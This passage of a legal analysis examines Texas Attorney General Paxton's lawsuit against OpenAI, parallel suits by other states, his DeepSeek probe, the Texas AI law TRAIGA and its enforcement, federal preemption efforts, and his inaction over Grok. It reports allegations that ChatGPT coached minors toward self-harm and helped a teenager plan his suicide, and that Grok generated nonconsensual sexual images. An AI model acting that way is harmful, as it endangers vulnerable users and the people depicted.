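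The complaint about age verification has another problem, because the act requires most services only to register a user's age. A free user who never opens an account may not trigger even that duty. The allegations about parents match the act's text more closely, since it requires a covered service to verify a parent's identity and relationship to the child.

The act also does not support the proposed ban on minors. It provides for children to use these services with limits and parental supervision, and excludes minors only from services on which more than a third of the material is harmful or obscene. The ban would therefore have to rest on the DTPA.

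The DTPA lets the attorney general ask a court to restrain a deceptive practice. If OpenAI has exaggerated ChatGPT's safety, a judge can order it to stop, and perhaps to add warnings. The request for approval of future models is harder to justify under the DTPA, because releasing a model isn't in itself a false statement, and a company could release a risky one while describing its risks accurately. A judge who granted that request would be creating a licensing system that the Legislature never enacted, with no statutory standard for the evaluator to apply.

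Texas can argue that warnings are inadequate when a company has repeatedly misled the public about danger, and that only an outside check can reliably prevent a repeat. That might justify an independent review of OpenAI's safety *claims*. Pieces agreed to something similar when it accepted a choice between explaining its accuracy figures and having an auditor check them, but companies can agree to conditions that a judge would not impose after a trial. The demand for pre-release approval may be most useful to Texas as an opening position in settlement talks.

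OpenAI would probably also argue that both parts of the injunction violate the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to rules that require official approval before publication. They have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does. Even if a chatbot's answers are not speech, adults and teenagers have an interest in receiving information, and a complete ban would cut Texas minors off from homework help as well as dangerous conversations. The Supreme Court's 2025 decision on pornographic sites is of limited help to Texas because it concerned material that states may lawfully keep from children.

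Texas's position in the SCOPE Act appeal adds a complication. Section 230 protects a service from liability for what others write, so Texas has good reason to call ChatGPT's answers OpenAI's own words. But stressing that point makes it easier for OpenAI to claim First Amendment protection for the answers and to invoke the SCOPE Act's exemption for content that a company generates itself. The misrepresentation claims mostly avoid this problem because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising.

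OpenAI can contest jurisdiction as Google did when it won the dismissal of a Texas suit in January 2025 because its staff had directed the disputed statements from outside the state. OpenAI is based in San Francisco but sells subscriptions to Texans, and the state can try to tie its claims to those sales. Altman has a better chance of being dismissed from the case, since Texas would have to link him personally to conduct aimed at the state. OpenAI might also contest the choice of Collin County, where Paxton has sued Discord and, under the same two laws, Snap, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*.

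Causation would be the hardest issue in an ordinary injury case. OpenAI has already disputed causation in a lawsuit over the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. His family alleges that the chatbot helped him plan his death. Both accounts could be true, and a jury would then have to decide how much the chatbot contributed.

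Texas may avoid most of that dispute, since it reads the DTPA as requiring no proof of harm. The deaths would then serve mainly as evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false, or that the company knew they were, and it would matter less that both shootings took place outside Texas. The deaths are more important to the injunction, because a judge will want to know how dangerous ChatGPT is before barring every minor in the state from using it.

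### How other states have sued

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in Highlands County on June 1, 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Much of the case resembles the later Texas one, including the allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing its risks. But Florida also brought product-liability and tort claims, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Those claims fit deaths and injuries better than a deceptive-trade law does, but they generally require proof that the product caused the harm. Florida also accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without verifiable parental consent. In April, the state had opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's role in the Florida State shooting.

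On October 14, nine days before Paxton filed, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia brought separate suits in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT coached children to harm themselves. OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections."

These suits make the charge of political targeting weaker on the merits, since officials without Paxton's ties to Musk have made similar allegations. They don't explain the timing of his suit, or why he asked for so much. A coalition of state attorneys general is also investigating OpenAI, which became public in June. The company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

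## DeepSeek, Grok and the Texas AI law

In February 2025, 20 months before he sued OpenAI, Paxton opened an investigation partly to protect American AI companies from their Chinese rival DeepSeek. Critics have since accused him of protecting Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people. Between the two disputes, Texas passed an AI law that Paxton does not appear to have used against anyone.

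### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose chatbot app became popular in the United States in January 2025. Paxton banned it from his office's devices that month. *Chinese app DeepSeek facing privacy investigation in Texas* (Miller, 2025) reports that he announced an investigation on February 14, making Texas the first US state to investigate the company. He also notified DeepSeek that its platform violated the TDPSA, the state's general privacy law.

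According to *Attorney General Ken Paxton Announces Investigation into DeepSeek* (Texas Attorney General's Office, 2025), the investigation covered DeepSeek's privacy practices and its claim that its model rivaled the best in the world, including OpenAI's o1. Paxton sent civil investigative demands to Google and Apple, asking for their analyses of the DeepSeek app and whatever DeepSeek had given them to get it into their app stores.

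His stated reasons concerned national security more than privacy law. He said DeepSeek appeared to be "no more than a proxy for the CCP," the Chinese Communist Party, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Launches DeepSeek Investigation Over Privacy Concerns* (2025). He also promised to act against CCP-aligned companies that were "illegally undercutting American technology companies," CBS News reported. Neither accusation describes a violation of the TDPSA. MediaPost's *Texas AG Demands Info From Google And Apple About DeepSeek* noted that Paxton did not explain how the app broke the law.

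No lawsuit, settlement or penalty appears to have followed. The Texas Attorney General's Office later listed among its achievements protecting Texans from "a Chinese artificial intelligence company that was violating Texas privacy law." The office was stating its own accusation as fact. When Paxton sent privacy notices to several other Chinese-owned companies, the press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Takes Legal Action Against Chinese Companies*, mentioned only the investigation of DeepSeek and the device ban.

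Texas has few ways to punish a company with no offices, staff or assets in the state. It can ban the company's app from government devices without going to court, but that protects only the government's data. It can also sue, though the company may argue, as Google did successfully in 2025, that its conduct wasn't aimed at Texas. If a Chinese company ignores the suit, Texas can win by default but may collect nothing, because a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce the penalty.

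The demands to Google and Apple were therefore the most practical part of Paxton's plan. Both companies do business in Texas, and removal from their app stores would probably hurt DeepSeek more than a judgment it could ignore. The TDPSA gives Paxton no obvious power to make the stores drop an app, but evidence that DeepSeek had misled Google and Apple might persuade them to remove it. Even then, other companies could keep offering DeepSeek's models to Texans, because DeepSeek publishes them for anyone to download.

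Paxton has gone further against companies that sell Chinese-linked hardware. In February 2026 he sued a router company, a drone company and a security-camera company under the DTPA, according to King & Spalding's *Texas Attorney General Intensifies DTPA Enforcement Against Companies with Alleged Chinese Affiliations* (2026). He alleged, among other things, that companies had hidden their Chinese connections and failed to warn customers that Chinese law might require the companies to share data with intelligence agencies. These cases are easier to bring because they concern specific statements about products on sale in Texas.

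### What the Texas AI law bans

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its sponsor, state Representative Giovanni Capriglione, first proposed a much broader bill with impact assessments and bias tests, modeled on the Colorado and European Union AI acts. He replaced it in March 2025 after industry objected and the Trump administration took office favoring lighter regulation (Driscoll 2026, *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*).

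The law applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. On paper, that includes DeepSeek. The bans depend heavily on intent, as the enacted text of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* makes clear:

| Banned use of AI | Who must comply | Intent the state must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Anyone | The person "intentionally aims" to encourage it |
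| Unlawful discrimination against a protected class | Anyone, with exceptions for many insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate |
| Infringing constitutional rights | Anyone | "Sole intent" to infringe them |
| Producing or distributing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes | Anyone | "Sole intent" to do so |
| Sexual text chats in which the system poses as a child | Anyone | Intentional development or distribution of such a system |
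| Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment or violates rights | Government | Intent to assign a score |
| Identifying people from biometric data or online images without consent, in violation of their rights | Government | A purpose of identifying a specific person |

Under the discrimination ban, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, does not prove intent by itself. A company whose hiring software rejects older applicants far more often than younger ones has not violated TRAIGA unless someone intended that result. Driscoll points out that the act also directs courts to read it broadly to protect people from foreseeable risks, and expects that judges will have to reconcile the two provisions in the first bias case.

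The act's disclosure duties are narrow. A state or local agency must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, even if that is obvious. Healthcare providers must tell patients when they use AI in relation to a service or treatment, normally by the date the treatment begins. That duty seems to cover a hospital that uses software like Pieces' to summarize records. The act does not generally require private companies to identify their chatbots as AI.

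### How enforcement works

Only the attorney general can sue under TRAIGA. He must run an online portal for complaints, and his office directs people with AI complaints to its privacy form. If a complaint alleges a violation, he can issue a CID asking about the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, performance metrics, known limitations and safeguards. The complaint requirement does little to limit him, because any Texan can file a complaint.

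If Paxton concludes that a company has violated the act, he must notify it in writing, identify the provision, and wait 60 days before suing. He cannot sue if, within that time, the company cures the violation and sends him a written statement, with supporting documents, that it has done so and has changed its policies to prevent a repeat.

Penalties depend on whether a court considers the violation curable:

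- $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, or for breaking the promises in a cure statement
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues

The attorney general can also seek an injunction, legal fees and investigation costs. If a court finds that a licensed business or professional violated the act, he can recommend that the licensing agency suspend or revoke the license or impose a penalty of up to $100,000.

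The law does not hold a company liable if someone else used its system in a banned way. A company also has a defence if it discovered the violation through user feedback, testing or compliance with state guidelines. Discovery through an internal review qualifies only if the company substantially follows a recognized risk-management framework, such as the one for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The law's text does not require the company to find the violation before the state does, or to then fix it.

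The Texas AI law, as enacted, presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, though the state can rebut this with evidence. Driscoll instead describes the presumption as a benefit of NIST's framework. Following the framework allows a company to use an internal review as a defence, so a company that adopts it but never checks its systems gains little.

### An example

Suppose a large landlord buys AI software to screen tenants and instructs it to reject applicants from a particular country. A rejected applicant files a complaint. The attorney general issues a CID, finds the instruction in the landlord's records and sends a notice of violation on March 1.

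He can sue no earlier than April 30. If the landlord deletes the instruction, changes its policy and sends the required statement by April 29, it can argue that it has cured the violation and owes nothing. The state could reply that deleting the instruction does not give a family the apartment it lost. The act does not define "cure", so a court would have to decide.

If the landlord ignored the notice and a court found that it had illegally rejected 40 people, the penalty would depend on whether each rejection is a separate violation, which the act also leaves unclear. If it is, the penalty would be $400,000 to $480,000 for curable violations and $3.2 million to $8 million for incurable ones. Continuing the violations for another 30 days could add $60,000 to $1.2 million. The software company would have a good defence because the landlord misused the product.

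If the landlord had never given such an instruction but the software still rejected far more people from that country, the state would need other evidence of intent to have a TRAIGA case.

### A narrower biometric law

TRAIGA also changed CUBI, the law behind the Meta and Google biometric cases. CUBI now exempts the use of biometric identifiers to develop or train AI, unless someone uses the system to identify specific individuals. It also has exemptions for security and for preventing fraud and other illegal activity.

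The new exemption probably covers a company that trains a video generator on millions of faces. It would not cover a face-recognition system like the one in the Meta case, because that system's purpose was to recognize particular people. If a company collects face data for training and later uses it for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions, CUBI's possession and destruction rules and its penalties apply.

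The Legislature barred companies from claiming that people consented merely because their photos were online, unless those people posted the photos themselves. But overall, lawmakers weakened the attorney general's most lucrative privacy statute just as AI companies were collecting more training data.

### No known cases under TRAIGA

By June 2026 no one had been sued or fined under TRAIGA, according to Driscoll, and the state had not announced any participants in the program that lets companies test AI with fewer licensing requirements. No public enforcement action appears to have followed by early December. Paxton's petition against OpenAI includes only counts under the DTPA and the SCOPE Act. The office may have sent notices that companies resolved privately, because the act's enforcement provisions do not require it to publish them.

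The OpenAI case helps explain why Paxton might avoid the new law. TRAIGA bans AI that encourages suicide or violence, which is close to what Texas accuses ChatGPT of doing. But the state would have to prove that OpenAI intended that result, and the petition describes a company that ignored dangers in a race for market share, which is closer to recklessness than intent. Paxton would also have had to give OpenAI 60 days to fix the problem, which means sending a notice by August 24 to sue on October 23. The DTPA requires neither proof that OpenAI meant to hurt anyone nor the 60-day wait.

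TRAIGA's top penalty is 20 times the DTPA's usual maximum, so the act could still be useful against a company whose internal documents show a plainly illegal purpose. Such companies are probably rare, and the state can already prosecute some of the conduct as a crime.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. Driscoll thinks TRAIGA is less vulnerable to a challenge than Colorado's law because it bans harmful conduct instead of requiring bias tests or changes to a model's output. The order exempts child-safety laws, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Some Texas lawmakers stand against Trump executive order targeting state AI laws*, and that exemption may protect the SCOPE Act.

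Congress can override a state law, but an executive order alone cannot. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also have overridden state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The dispute continued in late November, when the privacy group EPIC argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

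Many Texas Republicans have defended the state's authority. In November 2025, nine Republican and seven Democratic state senators wrote to Texas's US senators, urging them to support TRAIGA and oppose federal limits, according to Route Fifty's *Texas lawmakers from both parties oppose Trump’s order targeting state AI laws* (2025). Governor Greg Abbott was more cautious, saying in a signing statement attached to the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025) that he would tell executive agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law ended state enforcement.

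Paxton does not appear to have taken a public position on a federal ban on state AI laws. FOX 7 Austin reported that he did not sign a letter from 36 attorneys general opposing such a ban. Not signing is weak evidence that he supports the ban, but it is notable because he so often enforces state law against technology companies. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, accused him and Abbott of being willing to "bend the knee to Trump" and questioned whether Paxton would enforce Texas's AI laws.

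Paxton's lawsuits are harder to reconcile with federal preemption. He has asked a Texas judge to require outside approval for every new OpenAI model, which would be the kind of state control over AI that supporters of preemption want to prevent.

### Grok and the charge of favoritism

Grok is the chatbot of Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and now SpaceX Super Intelligence. In December 2025 the company gave all users tools to create and edit images. Within weeks, people were using them to make realistic sexual images of women without their consent, and researchers warned that some of the images appeared to show children.

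Forty-three Democrats in the Texas House asked for an investigation in a January 2026 letter. California's attorney general opened one on January 14, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), and later sent a cease-and-desist letter. State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes* noted that Arizona also opened one. Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI that month, arguing that Grok "merits special attention" even though other AI products had similar problems, according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*.

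In October, Klibanoff reported that Texas had taken no action against Musk. Musk had given $158 million in September to the main super PAC, or independent spending group, supporting Senate Republicans, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk donates over $150 million to Senate GOP group*. The money did not go to Paxton, but Birenbaum and Serrano (2026), in *Elon Musk is the donor behind Senate Republicans’ massive rescue mission*, credit it with transforming his race. The next month Paxton sued Musk's competitor OpenAI.

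The case for favoritism is weaker under TRAIGA alone, because Paxton had a good legal reason not to sue over Grok under that law. Its ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material applies to systems whose "sole intent" is to make or distribute them. Grok also answers questions and writes code, so the company could defeat the claim by pointing to nearly any of the chatbot's other uses. It could also argue that its users were the ones who misused the system.

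Paxton could also have used consumer-protection law, as the Democratic attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon did when they sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). Virginia alleges that X, Musk's social network, misled the public in January about changes meant to stop Grok from showing real people in revealing clothes, when users could still make such images through a separate app and website. It also accuses the companies of removing standard safeguards and marketing a "spicy mode" to attract users.

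SpaceX Super Intelligence said it had promptly tightened protections after "bad actors" misused the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. That could be a good defence, but many of Paxton's DTPA cases, including the one against OpenAI, are based on a gap between what a company says about safety and what its product does.

Jurisdiction would also have been simpler, because SpaceX and X have their headquarters in Texas and could not easily use the argument that won Google a dismissal. Paxton could have opened an investigation without enough evidence to sue. He opened one into Meta's AI glasses over a privacy slogan. The *PFLAG* ruling had also made CIDs harder to challenge. He might have sent Musk's companies a confidential demand, but he usually announces investigations of well-known AI companies.

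The other states' suits against OpenAI do not explain why Paxton left Grok alone. Arizona's Democratic attorney general investigated xAI and later sued OpenAI. The Republican attorneys general of Idaho and Kansas also sued OpenAI, and both had joined the January letter about Grok, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office.

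The timing of Musk's September donation does not prove that he bought protection. It came eight months after the outcry over Grok, so it cannot have caused Paxton's initial inaction, although Paxton may have hoped for Musk's support. Paxton may also have been reluctant to pursue a major Texas employer, or thought other cases were stronger. He does not appear to have publicly explained the decision or answered the charge of favoritism. Without an explanation, his different treatment of OpenAI and Grok is reasonable grounds for suspicion, mainly because an investigation would have required so little of him.

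Paxton's successor, Nathan Johnson, campaigned on investigating Musk, according to Talking Points Memo's *New Dem Texas AG Campaigned on Investigating Elon Musk* (2026). The quoted remark is about whether Musk's wealth and connections give him preferential access to state contracts, and does not mention Grok.
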